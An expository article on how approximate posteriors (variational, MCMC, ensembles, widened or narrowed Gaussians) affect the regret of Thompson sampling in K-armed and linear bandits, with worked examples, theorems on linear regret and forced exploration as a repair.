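# Regret of Thompson sampling and ensemble sampling under approximate posteriors

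## The bandit problem, regret and Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a rule for choosing actions whose payoffs an agent must learn from experience. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of its environment, draws one model at random from that distribution, and takes the action that would be best if that model were true. Thompson proposed the rule in 1933 for clinical trials with two treatments. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), academics largely ignored it for about eighty years, until two influential articles showed that it performed strongly in practice. Companies including Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn have since used it for tasks such as choosing which advertisement to show.

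Most theorems about Thompson sampling assume that the agent samples from the exact posterior, but an agent whose model is a neural network can only sample from an approximation. The effect on regret depends on the kind of approximation error and on whether the error shrinks as data arrive.

### Bandits and regret

The simplest setting is the $K$-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In each of $T$ rounds, the agent pulls one of $K$ arms and receives a random reward. Arm $a$ has a fixed mean reward $\mu_a$ that the agent does not know, and the agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulls. It must therefore split its rounds between arms that have given high rewards so far (exploitation) and arms it knows little about (exploration).

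When there are many actions, trying each one separately is impractical, and the agent needs a model that uses the rewards of some actions to estimate those of others. The standard model is the linear bandit, in which each action is a vector $x$ of $d$ known features and its mean reward is the inner product $\langle x, \theta^*\rangle$ with an unknown parameter vector $\theta^*$. Each pull gives information about every action that shares features with the one chosen, and the set of actions can even be infinite. The K-armed bandit is the special case in which $d = K$ and each arm has a single feature that no other arm shares.

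Regret measures how much reward the agent loses by not knowing the best action from the start. Write $\mu^*$ for the highest mean, $\Delta_a = \mu^* - \mu_a$ for the gap of arm $a$, $A_t$ for the arm pulled in round $t$, and $N_a(T)$ for the number of times the agent pulls arm $a$ in $T$ rounds. For one fixed environment $\theta$, the frequentist regret is

$$R(T,\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^* - \mu_{A_t}\right)\right] = \sum_{a} \Delta_a\, \mathbb{E}[N_a(T)].$$

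In a linear bandit the loss in round $t$ is $\langle x^* - X_t, \theta^*\rangle$, where $x^*$ is the best action and $X_t$ the one the agent took. Bayesian regret averages the same quantity over environments drawn from a prior $\Pi_0$, the distribution that describes what the agent takes to be likely before it has any data:

$$BR(T) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Pi_0}\left[R(T,\theta)\right].$$

A frequentist bound that holds in every environment also bounds the Bayesian regret. The converse is false, because an agent can do well on average but very badly in a few environments that the prior gives little weight. Russo and Van Roy (2013) prove a partial converse in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*. If the Bayesian regret is of order $g(T)$, an environment drawn from the prior is unlikely to have regret above a large multiple of $g(T)$.

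The most important property of a regret bound is how it grows with $T$. If regret is sublinear, the average loss per round, which is regret divided by $T$, goes to zero. By the formula above, so does the share of rounds spent on each inferior arm. In this sense the agent eventually learns to act well, though it may still pull a bad arm occasionally. If regret is linear, the loss per round does not go to zero. Suppose one agent has regret of exactly $\sqrt{KT}$ with ten arms. It loses about 316 units in 10,000 rounds and about 3,160 in a million, so its loss per round falls from 0.03 to 0.003. A second agent settles on an arm whose gap is 0.1. It loses 1,000 units in 10,000 rounds and 100,000 in a million, so its loss per round stays at 0.1. More data will not help it, because it never pulls the arm that would correct its mistake.

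### The algorithm

Let $\Pi_t$ be the posterior distribution over environments at the start of round $t$, given the prior and all the rewards so far. In each round, a Thompson sampling agent does the following.

1. It draws one model $\tilde\theta_t$ from $\Pi_t$.
2. It takes the action with the highest mean reward under $\tilde\theta_t$.
3. It observes the reward.
4. It updates the posterior by Bayes' rule, multiplying the density of each model by the probability which that model gave to the observed reward, and rescaling so that the total is one.

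The agent thus takes each action with the posterior probability that the action is best, so the method is also called probability matching.

*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Arms 1 and 2 have true means 0.6 and 0.5, and their rewards have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2. The prior misleadingly favors arm 2. It is Gaussian for each arm, with mean 0.1 for arm 1, mean 0.9 for arm 2, and standard deviation 0.5 for both. Gaussian priors and Gaussian noise are conjugate, meaning that the posterior is also Gaussian. Its precision (one over the variance) is the prior precision, $1/0.5^2 = 4$, plus $1/0.2^2 = 25$ for each reward observed from that arm. After each reward, the new mean is the average of the old mean and the reward, weighted by their precisions.

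In round 1, the draw for arm 1 minus the draw for arm 2 has mean −0.8 and standard deviation 0.71, so arm 1 has the larger draw with a probability of about 13%. Suppose the agent draws 0.3 for arm 1 and 1.1 for arm 2. It pulls arm 2 and, for simplicity, receives a reward equal to that arm's true mean, 0.5. The posterior for arm 2 now has precision 29 and mean $(4 \times 0.9 + 25 \times 0.5)/29 \approx 0.56$. The posterior for arm 1 does not change. In round 2, the agent draws 0.7 for arm 1, which is 1.2 standard deviations above its posterior mean, and 0.5 for arm 2. It pulls arm 1 and receives a reward of 0.6, so the posterior mean for arm 1 rises to $(4 \times 0.1 + 25 \times 0.6)/29 \approx 0.53$.

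| At the start of | Arm 1: mean (s.d.) | Arm 2: mean (s.d.) | Chance of pulling arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.10 (0.50) | 0.90 (0.50) | 13% |
| Round 2 | 0.10 (0.50) | 0.56 (0.19) | 20% |
| Round 3 | 0.53 (0.19) | 0.56 (0.19) | 46% |

The agent pulled arm 1 in round 2 only because the posterior for that arm was wide. With the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the chance of pulling arm 1 in that round would have been about 1.5%. A greedy agent, which always pulls the arm with the highest posterior mean, would have pulled arm 2 in both rounds. It would very probably keep pulling arm 2 forever, with a regret of 0.1 per round, because its estimate for arm 2 would settle near 0.5 while its estimate for arm 1, which it never pulls, would stay at 0.1.

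The width of the posterior also directs exploration toward arms that might be the best. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that has pulled two arms a thousand times each, with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and a third arm only five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling picks the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third arms have similar estimated success rates, but of the two, only the third could still turn out to be the best. An agent that explores by picking an arm uniformly at random would waste trials on the second arm by trying it as often as the third.

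### What exact sampling achieves with K arms

For K arms the theory is close to complete. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, assume independent rewards between 0 and 1 and a uniform prior on each mean. They prove frequentist regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$, whatever the true means are. No algorithm can beat order $\sqrt{KT}$ in the worst case, so this bound is within a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$ of the best possible. When the gaps are fixed, regret grows only like $\ln T$. A later version with the same title (Agrawal and Goyal, 2013) adds that with Gaussian priors the rate is $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, which cannot be improved for that form of the algorithm.

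Russo and Van Roy reach order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ for Bayesian regret. They too need rewards between 0 and 1, but they allow any prior, including priors that correlate the arms. Their proof is worth following, because it shows where exactness enters. Let $U_t(a)$ be any upper confidence bound on the mean of arm $a$, that is, a number computed from past data that exceeds $\mu_a$ with high probability. Given the past, the arm $A_t$ that the agent pulls and the truly best arm $A^*$ have the same distribution, since the agent samples from the posterior. So $U_t(A_t)$ and $U_t(A^*)$ have the same expectation, and adding one and subtracting the other leaves the expected loss unchanged:

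$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mu_{A^*} - \mu_{A_t}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[U_t(A_t) - \mu_{A_t}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\mu_{A^*} - U_t(A^*)\right].$$

The second term is at most zero whenever the confidence bound holds. The first is roughly the width of the confidence interval for the arm the agent pulls, which is of order $\sqrt{\log T/n}$ after $n$ pulls of that arm. Summing $1/\sqrt{n}$ over the pulls of one arm gives at most $2\sqrt{N_a(T)}$. The pull counts $N_a(T)$ add up to $T$, so the sum of their square roots over all the arms is at most $\sqrt{KT}$, which gives the bound.

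A later bound on Bayesian regret is lower when the agent starts out knowing more about which arm is best. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, show that the regret is at most $\sqrt{K\,H(A^*)\,T/2}$, where $H(A^*)$ is the entropy of the prior distribution of the best arm and measures how unsure the agent is about which arm that is. With ten arms, 10,000 rounds and no idea which arm is best, the bound is about 339. If the prior gives one arm a 99% chance of being best and splits the rest evenly, the bound is about 62.

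### Ridge regression and linear bandits

In a linear bandit the agent estimates $\theta^*$ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda > 0$ on large parameters. After $t$ rounds with actions $X_1, \dots, X_t$ and rewards $Y_1, \dots, Y_t$,

$$V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s=1}^{t} X_s X_s^{\top}, \qquad \hat\theta_t = V_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t} X_s Y_s.$$

The design matrix $V_t$ records how much the agent has explored each direction of feature space. It replaces the pull counts used for K arms, and when each arm has its own feature, it is diagonal with entries $\lambda + N_a(t)$. The uncertainty about the mean reward of an action $x$ is proportional to $\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1} x}$. For example, with two features, $\lambda = 1$, and nine pulls of the action $(1,0)$, $V_t$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 1. This norm is then 0.32 for $(1,0)$ and still 1 for $(0,1)$,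 which the agent has never tried. For the unit vector halfway between them, which the agent has also never tried, the nine pulls reduce it from 1 to 0.74.

The same quantities have a Bayesian interpretation. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior on $\theta^*$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/\lambda$ in every direction, the posterior is exactly $\mathcal{N}(\hat\theta_t, \sigma^2 V_t^{-1})$. Linear Thompson sampling draws a parameter vector from this posterior and takes the action whose inner product with it is largest.

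Russo and Van Roy show that the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling is of order $d\sqrt{T}\ln T$ for any compact set of actions, which is the best possible rate up to the logarithm. The frequentist benchmark is worse by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. In *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, Agrawal and Goyal (2012) assume light-tailed noise and vectors of length at most one, and prove regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, with high probability. Their agent draws from a distribution wider than the posterior by a factor of order $\sqrt{d\log T}$, a device known as variance inflation, so this rate does not apply to exact sampling.

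Linear Thompson sampling cannot in general do without the widening, according to Hamidi and Bayati (2020) in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*. They construct linear bandits in which the agent assumes a slightly wrong variance for the prior or the noise, samples from the resulting posterior without inflation, and incurs linear regret for a number of rounds exponential in $d$. Russo and Van Roy show in another result that starting from the wrong prior multiplies the bound on Bayesian regret by at most the largest ratio between the true prior density and the assumed one. The two results are compatible because this ratio can grow exponentially with $d$. If the true standard deviation is half the assumed one in each of 20 dimensions, the ratio is $2^{20}$, about a million, and the resulting bound, though sublinear, is uninformative until $T$ is extremely large.

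Regret also depends on the geometry of the action set. Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, prove that unmodified Thompson sampling attains frequentist regret of order $d\sqrt{T}\log T$ when the action set is smooth and strongly convex, such as a ball. On such a set, a small change in the sampled parameter produces a small change in the action, so even unpromising draws yield information. The failures rely on an action that loses reward and reveals nothing. Most action sets in practice are finite lists, so $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ remains the general benchmark for linear bandits.

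### Why neural networks force an approximation

All of these agents can sample from their posterior because it has a closed form. The posterior over a neural network's weights has no closed form because the weights enter the predictions nonlinearly. Normalizing it would require an integral over all the weights, often millions of them, so the agent has to sample from an approximate posterior $Q_t$ instead, which can be obtained in several ways.

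Variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians with independent weights. It is fast, but even the closest member may be a poor approximation.

Markov chain Monte Carlo runs a random walk through the space of weights, designed so that its long-run distribution is the posterior. The agent must stop the walk long before it converges, so the samples come from an approximation to the posterior.

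An ensemble is a set of $m$ models, each trained on a differently perturbed version of the data. In each round, the agent picks one of the models at random. This method is attractive because it requires only the ability to train a model and to find the best action under it, as Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026) point out in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*.

Whichever method the agent uses, it no longer pulls each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is best. The first step of the proof for K arms then fails, because $U_t(A_t)$ and $U_t(A^*)$ need not have the same expectation. The difference between them adds to the regret in every round where it is positive.

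## How a small lasting error in the posterior causes linear regret

An agent that samples from an approximate posterior $Q_t$ makes some error in every round. Phan and colleagues proved for K-armed bandits that regret need not be sublinear even if this error, under their chosen measure, stays below a threshold $\epsilon$ in every round, however small $\epsilon$ is. The agent may try a bad arm too often (over-exploration) or the best arm too rarely (under-exploration), and the choice of measure determines which of these failures a small error still permits.

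### The α-divergence

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with densities $p$ and $q$, the α-divergence is

$$D_\alpha(P,Q) = \frac{1-\int q^{1-\alpha}\,p^{\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. At $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives zero divided by zero, so one takes the limit. The limits are the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

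$$D_0(P,Q) = \mathrm{KL}(Q,P) = \int q\log\frac{q}{p}, \qquad D_1(P,Q) = \mathrm{KL}(P,Q) = \int p\log\frac{p}{q}.$$

Here $P$ is the exact posterior $\Pi_t$ and $Q$ is the approximation $Q_t$. The order $\alpha$ matters most where one density is zero, or nearly zero, and the other is not. If $q = 0$ where $p$ is positive, the approximation misses some of the posterior's mass. The term $q^{1-\alpha}$ is then zero for $\alpha < 1$, which keeps the divergence finite, but it is infinite for $\alpha > 1$. If $p = 0$ where $q$ is positive, the approximation puts mass where the posterior has none. The term $p^{\alpha}$ is then zero for $\alpha > 0$, which keeps the divergence finite, but it is infinite for $\alpha < 0$. The limits at 0 and 1 follow the same pattern. In the table below, $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities that an agent with two arms assigns to a particular arm being better.

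| Mismatch | $P$ | $Q$ | $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$, $\alpha=0$ | $D_{1/2}(P,Q)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing mass | 1% | 0% | 0.01 | 0.02 | infinite |
| Misplaced mass | 0% | 1% | infinite | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A small divergence therefore allows missing mass at orders of 0 and below, misplaced mass at orders of 1 and above, and both at orders in between. Approximation methods differ in the same way. Variational inference usually minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$, so it tends to fit the posterior's main peak and leave out smaller ones. Expectation propagation aims for a small $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$, so it tends to cover the whole posterior, along with the gaps between its peaks.

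An agent's regret depends on the arms it pulls, and many models have the same best arm. Phan and colleagues show that grouping models by their best arm never increases the divergence, so a bound on the error over models also bounds the error over choices of arm.

### Over-exploration: the agent keeps trying the wrong arm

Phan and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers every $\alpha > 0$. Suppose arm 1 is better than arm 2 by a gap $\Delta$, and let $p_t$ be the exact posterior probability that arm 1 is better. The theorem needs only a prior that gives the wrong ranking some positive probability. To construct $Q_t$, one takes the exact posterior density $\pi_t$, divides it by a constant $r > 1$ wherever arm 1 is better, and moves the mass this frees to the models in which arm 2 is better:

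$$q_t(\theta) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{r}\,\pi_t(\theta) & \text{if } \mu_1 > \mu_2,\\[2mm] \dfrac{1-p_t/r}{1-p_t}\,\pi_t(\theta) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The total mass is $p_t/r + (1 - p_t/r) = 1$, so this is a valid distribution. An agent that samples from it pulls arm 1 with probability $p_t/r$, which is at most $1/r$ however concentrated the exact posterior becomes. It therefore pulls arm 2 with probability at least $1 - 1/r$ in every round.

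The error at $\alpha = 1$ is the average of $\log(\pi_t/q_t)$ under the exact posterior. This logarithm equals $\log r$ where arm 1 is better and is negative elsewhere, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_t,Q_t) = p_t\log r + (1-p_t)\log\frac{1-p_t}{1-p_t/r} \le \log r.$$

Setting $r = e^{\epsilon}$ keeps the error within $\epsilon$ in every round. The agent then pulls arm 2 with probability at least $1 - e^{-\epsilon}$, and each such pull costs $\Delta$, so

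$$\text{loss per round} \ge \Delta\,(1-e^{-\epsilon}).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the loss is at least 0.000995 per round, or about 995 in a million rounds. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, report that the regret of exact Thompson sampling in a two-armed Gaussian bandit with noise variance one approaches $(2/\Delta)\log T$ on typical runs. For noise variance $\sigma^2$, the factor becomes $2\sigma^2/\Delta$. With the same gap and a noise standard deviation of 0.2, the regret of exact sampling is about 11 in a million rounds.

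The same construction works for other orders $\alpha$, and when the error $\epsilon$ is small, the regret per round is about $\alpha\epsilon\Delta$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the total regret over the million rounds is at least 499 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and at least 1,961 for $\alpha = 2$.

This agent pulls both arms regularly, so the exact posterior becomes more and more certain that arm 1 is better. The loss comes entirely from the sampler, which keeps a fixed share of its probability on arm 2 despite this evidence. Even if the agent samples from $Q_t$ for only the first tenth of the rounds and then follows the best possible policy, its regret is still linear in $T$, because the later rounds do not remove the loss already incurred.

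The construction fails for $\alpha \le 0$. As $p_t$ approaches one, the exact posterior's mass on the wrong ranking vanishes while the sampler's does not, so $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t,\Pi_t)$ grows without limit. A lasting bound on $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t,\Pi_t)$ therefore forces the agent to abandon the wrong arm once the exact posterior's mass on the wrong ranking has vanished, but it does not guarantee that this mass will ever vanish.

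### Under-exploration: the agent never tries the best arm

Theorem 2 covers every $\alpha < 1$, and its sampler never picks arm 1 at all. The construction discards every model in which arm 1 is better and rescales the rest:

$$q_t(\theta) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi_t(\theta)}{1-p_t} & \text{if } \mu_2 > \mu_1,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent pulls arm 2 in every round and loses the gap $\Delta$ each time. On the models that remain, the ratio $q_t/\pi_t$ is $1/(1-p_t)$, so $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t,\Pi_t) = \log(1/(1-p_t))$. This error is small as long as the exact posterior puts most of its mass on the wrong ranking. The hard part of the construction is keeping the data from moving that mass to the correct ranking.

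Phan and colleagues achieve this with a condition on the prior: the mean of arm 2 must be independent of the difference $\mu_1 - \mu_2$. Imagine a hospital that knows neither the recovery rate under its standard treatment nor how much a new treatment would add to it, and regards the two quantities as unrelated. If it gives every patient the standard treatment, it learns the recovery rate ever more precisely and learns nothing about the difference. In the same way, an agent that pulls only arm 2 gains no information about the ranking. The posterior probability of the wrong ranking stays at its prior value, $z$, and the error is the same in every round:

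$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t,\Pi_t) = \log\frac{1}{z}.$$

If $z = 0.99$, the error is about 0.01. With a gap of 0.1, the agent's regret over a million rounds is 100,000, about a hundred times the minimum regret of the over-exploring sampler with an error of about the same size. Exact Thompson sampling would have pulled arm 1 in about one round in a hundred, and the agent would soon have learned from those pulls that arm 1 was better. A probability of 1% is close to zero in KL divergence, but an agent that gives arm 1 zero probability never pulls it and so never gets that evidence. The prior does not cause the linear regret, since Russo and Van Roy's bound for exact sampling holds for any prior.

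Theorem 2 holds because the posterior never becomes certain. If it did, a bounded KL error should force the agent's choices to agree with the posterior's. This follows from a known inequality for discrete distributions, which states that $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ is at least the squared total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event) times a factor that grows without limit as $P$ becomes concentrated. Because the failure depends on the posterior staying uncertain, a little forced exploration can fix it when $\alpha \le 0$ but cannot help the over-exploring agent.

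The independence condition simplifies the arithmetic, but a sampler of this kind can also keep its error bounded under more ordinary priors. In the worked example of the previous section, where the two arms have independent priors, the exact agent pulled arm 1 with probability 13% in the first round. If the agent pulls only arm 2, that probability rises to about 21% and levels off as the estimate for arm 2 converges to 0.5. The error of a sampler that never picks arm 1 would therefore rise from about 0.14 to about 0.24 and stay there. It would grow without limit only if the pulls of arm 2 revealed which arm was better, for instance if the agent already knew that the mean of arm 1 was 0.6.

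The loss of $\Delta$ per round is frequentist regret in an environment that is unlikely under the prior. When $z = 0.99$, arm 1 has only a 1% prior probability of being better. In the other 99% of environments, the agent always pulls the best arm and has no regret. If the gap averages 0.1 in the environments where arm 1 is better, the Bayesian regret is 0.001 per round. Over a million rounds, that adds up to 1,000, compared with a frequentist regret of 100,000 in an environment with a gap of 0.1. Both grow linearly, but the Bayesian regret per round is the average gap multiplied by $1 - z = 1 - e^{-\epsilon}$, which is the same function of the error as in Theorem 1.

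Theorem 2 requires a larger error when the prior is less confident in the wrong ranking. With $z = 0.5$, its sampler has an error of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, which is not small. Phan and colleagues conjecture that regret might become sublinear when the error falls below the value that corresponds to the prior, but they note that nobody could compute this threshold for complicated priors. In Theorem 1, by contrast, the over-exploring sampler has linear regret at any error level under any prior that leaves both rankings possible.

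### How far the two theorems reach

Both samplers always move probability from arm 1 to arm 2, and the theorems concern environments in which arm 1 is better. If arm 2 were better, the same samplers would reduce regret. The designer of a variational or Monte Carlo method does not know which arm is better, so the method's errors need not consistently favor the worse one. Phan and colleagues claim that a small constant divergence does not by itself guarantee low regret, not that it makes low regret impossible.

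Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, treat this linear regret as a worst case and contrast it with the strong performance of approximate methods in practice. They show that bounding a single α-divergence is not enough in linear bandits, but that bounding two together preserves the known rate of regret.

More ordinary approximations may or may not behave like these constructions. The simplest example is a Gaussian posterior with the right mean but the wrong width.

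### A simulation with widths that are too large and too small

Phan and colleagues simulated the two-armed example of the previous section, in which arm 1 is better by 0.1 but the prior favors arm 2. They compared exact Thompson sampling with two samplers that keep the posterior mean but multiply its covariance by a constant $c^2$. The over-dispersed sampler uses $c = 4.5$, so its standard deviations are 4.5 times too large. The under-dispersed sampler uses $c = 0.3$. The formula for the KL divergence between two-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean gives

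$$\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_t,Q_t) = \frac{1}{c^2}-1+2\log c \approx 2.06 \ \ (c=4.5), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q_t,\Pi_t) = c^2-1-2\log c \approx 1.50\ \ (c=0.3).$$

Neither expression depends on $t$, so the errors last forever. They are also far larger than the error of 0.01 used above.

Over 1,000 repetitions of 100 rounds, both agents had higher average regret than the exact agent, but for different reasons. The over-dispersed agent pulled arm 2 more often than the exact agent did, though most of its posterior mass was still on the correct ranking after 100 rounds. The under-dispersed agent pulled mostly arm 2, and its posterior still covered both rankings.

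Phan and colleagues then separated the effect of a sampler's choices from the effect of the data it collects. The over-dispersed sampler's regret hardly changed when it used a posterior updated by exact Thompson sampling, and exact sampling had its usual regret when it used the posterior updated by the over-dispersed sampler. The over-dispersed sampler's excess regret therefore came from its choices alone. The under-dispersed sampler's regret fell significantly when it used a posterior updated by exact sampling, and exact sampling did about as badly as the under-dispersed sampler when it used that sampler's posterior. The under-dispersed sampler's excess regret therefore came from its data, which contained too little about arm 1.

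These results match the mechanisms of both theorems, and Phan and colleagues use the example to motivate the theorems. But a hundred rounds are too few to distinguish linear regret from regret that levels off later.

### Why a uniformly widened Gaussian still learns

The over-dispersed Gaussian has a large, constant error, but it is not an instance of Theorem 1. Let $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ be the posterior means and $s_t$ the standard deviation of the difference $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ under the exact posterior. The widened agent pulls arm 2 with probability

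$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2}{c\,s_t}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. As the agent pulls both arms, $s_t$ shrinks toward zero while $c$ stays fixed, so this probability also goes to zero. In Theorem 1 it stays above $1 - 1/r$.

Suppose the gap is 0.1, as in the simulation, and the agent has pulled each arm 50 times and has correct estimates. Exact sampling would pick arm 2 about 0.6% of the time, and the widened sampler would pick it about 29% of the time. The widened sampler's probability falls to about 0.6% only after 1,000 pulls of each arm. It behaves like an exact sampler with about a twentieth of the data, because its variance is $4.5^2 \approx 20$ times too large.

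The KL error measures the difference between the two distributions relative to the posterior's width, so it stays constant when both Gaussians shrink by the same factor. But once both distributions lie almost entirely on the side where arm 1 is better, they lead to almost the same choices. The error over choices of arm therefore goes to zero, even though the error over models remains 2.06.

Published regret bounds support this calculation. Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*, widen the posterior deliberately, so that an experimenter can compute valid confidence intervals from data that a bandit algorithm has collected. If $\gamma$ is the factor by which they multiply the variance, they prove that regret in a K-armed Gaussian bandit is at most of order

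$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\gamma}{\Delta_a}\log\left(\frac{T\Delta_a^2}{\gamma}\right)$$

for large $T$, which is at most about $\gamma$ times the bound for exact sampling. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, prove a bound of the same form for a broader class of light-tailed rewards. In their simulations with six arms and 5,000 repetitions per experiment, exact Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, but widening added less than the upper bounds would suggest.

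Both papers let the factor grow with $T$, although in Yan and Zhong it may grow as slowly as $\log\log\log T$. With a constant factor $c$, the widened sampler can be viewed as an exact sampler with the wrong assumptions. Multiplying the posterior covariance by $c^2$ gives the same distribution as multiplying both the prior variance and the assumed noise variance by $c^2$. The posterior mean does not change because the prior and the data keep their relative weights. The widened agent therefore runs exact Thompson sampling with an assumed noise standard deviation of 0.9, when the true value is 0.2.

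The limit that Fan and Glynn use depends on the noise variance the agent assumes, so the leading term of the widened agent's regret is $(2c^2\sigma^2/\Delta)\log T$. The next table applies this to the simulated bandit and compares it with the lower bound for a Theorem 1 sampler with the same $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_t,Q_t)$.

| Rounds | Exact sampling (leading term) | Widened Gaussian, KL error 2.06 (leading term) | Theorem 1 sampler, KL error 2.06 (at least) |
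|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 149 | 872 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 | 224 | 87,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 15 | 298 | 8,700,000 |

The same divergence can therefore occur with either logarithmic or linear regret, depending on whether the misplaced probability shrinks with the posterior or stays on the wrong arm. The simulation was too short to show this. The leading term corresponds to about 750 pulls of arm 2 by round 100, which is impossible, so the widened agent was still far from the stage at which its regret levels off.

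Linear bandits are an even clearer example, because the frequentist guarantee discussed earlier relies on a widened posterior. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) widens the posterior by raising the likelihood to a small power when updating, which makes each observation count for less. With a power proportional to $1/d$, the paper obtains regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}\log T$, and a lower bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ shows that the widening does cause the extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$. In 20 dimensions, multiplying a Gaussian's covariance by 20 gives $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_t,Q_t)\approx 20$, a very large error by the standards of Theorem 1, yet regret stays sublinear with widening on this scale.

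### Why a narrowed Gaussian is more dangerous

Unlike the sampler in Theorem 2, the narrowed Gaussian with $c = 0.3$ gives every arm a positive probability of being chosen, but that probability can be very small for an arm the agent has not tried. In the simulated example, the posterior for an untried arm 1 has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.5, which the sampler reduces to 0.15. Once the estimate for arm 2 has settled near 0.5, the draw for arm 1 must be at least 2.7 standard deviations above its mean for the agent to choose it. This happens about 0.4% of the time, or once in 260 rounds. Under exact sampling, the draw must be only 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, which happens about 21% of the time.

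In the first round, when the prior mean for arm 2 is still 0.9, the narrowed agent's chance of trying arm 1 is below one in 10,000. If we ignore the noise in arm 2's rewards, the narrowed agent has about a 70% chance of never trying arm 1 in the simulation's 100 rounds. The exact agent has only about an 11% chance of not having tried it after ten rounds.

Eventually the narrowed agent does try arm 1, so the long-run question is what happens when the first few rewards are disappointing. Fan and Glynn answer it for two-armed Gaussian bandits in which the agent assumes a noise variance of $\sigma^2$ and the true variance is $\sigma_0^2$. They show that the probability of pulling the worse arm more than $x$ times falls roughly like

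$$x^{-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}$$

over a range of $x$ that extends almost to $T$. Their proof is for a rule based on upper confidence bounds, and they state that the result also holds for Thompson sampling with Gaussian priors.

Narrowing the posterior is equivalent to assuming too little noise, so the exponent for the narrowed agent is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Runs with very large losses are then common enough to dominate the average, and expected regret grows roughly like $T^{0.91}$. This is barely sublinear, since every tenfold increase in the number of rounds reduces the average loss per round by only about 19%. For the widened agent, the exponent is about 20, and runs with very large losses become extremely rare. Overstating the variance by a constant factor multiplies regret by about that factor, whereas understating it changes regret's growth rate.

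Fan and Glynn prove that, for algorithms with the best possible logarithmic regret, the estimates for inferior arms remain accurate even in runs with very large regret. In those runs the agent has instead underestimated the best arm, most likely because of a few low early rewards, and it then pulls that arm too seldom to discover the mistake. A narrow sampler makes this more likely, since the agent stops trying the arm after fewer low rewards. In linear bandits a wrong variance can be worse still, as in Hamidi and Bayati's examples.

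Exact sampling with the correct variance has an exponent of one, which is the boundary between logarithmic and polynomial regret, so any understatement of the variance makes regret grow as a power of $T$. *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* (2013) contains a similar result for agents that must also learn the noise variance. Priors that give too little weight to large variances make the agent underestimate the chance that an arm is better than it looks. Some of these priors make expected regret grow as a power of $T$, because rare runs have very large losses.

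When the posterior is slightly too narrow, regret grows as a small power of $T$. In the two-armed Gaussian bandit, a covariance that is 10% too small gives an error of only $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t,\Pi_t) \approx 0.005$, and regret grows roughly like $T^{0.1}$. Because $T^{0.1}$ is about 4 at a million rounds, the effect would be hard to detect in an experiment of ordinary length.

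## Repairs that tolerate a lasting error

A designer cannot always remove an error in the sampler that an experiment would barely reveal. Some methods keep regret sublinear even though the error persists. The agent can add a few random pulls, use an approximation whose error stays bounded in both directions, or sample from a distribution wider than the posterior.

### Forced exploration

An under-exploring sampler fails because it never collects the data that would correct it. Phan and colleagues fix this by forcing the agent to collect that data. In round $t$, the agent does the following.

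1. With probability $\eta_t$, it pulls an arm uniformly at random.
2. Otherwise, it samples from $Q_t$ as before and pulls the arm that is best under the draw.

The exploration rate $\eta_t$ must go to zero, but slowly enough that $\sum_t \eta_t = \infty$. A rate of $1/t$ works because its sum over $T$ rounds grows like $\log T$, while $1/t^2$ shrinks too fast, with a sum that never exceeds 1.65.

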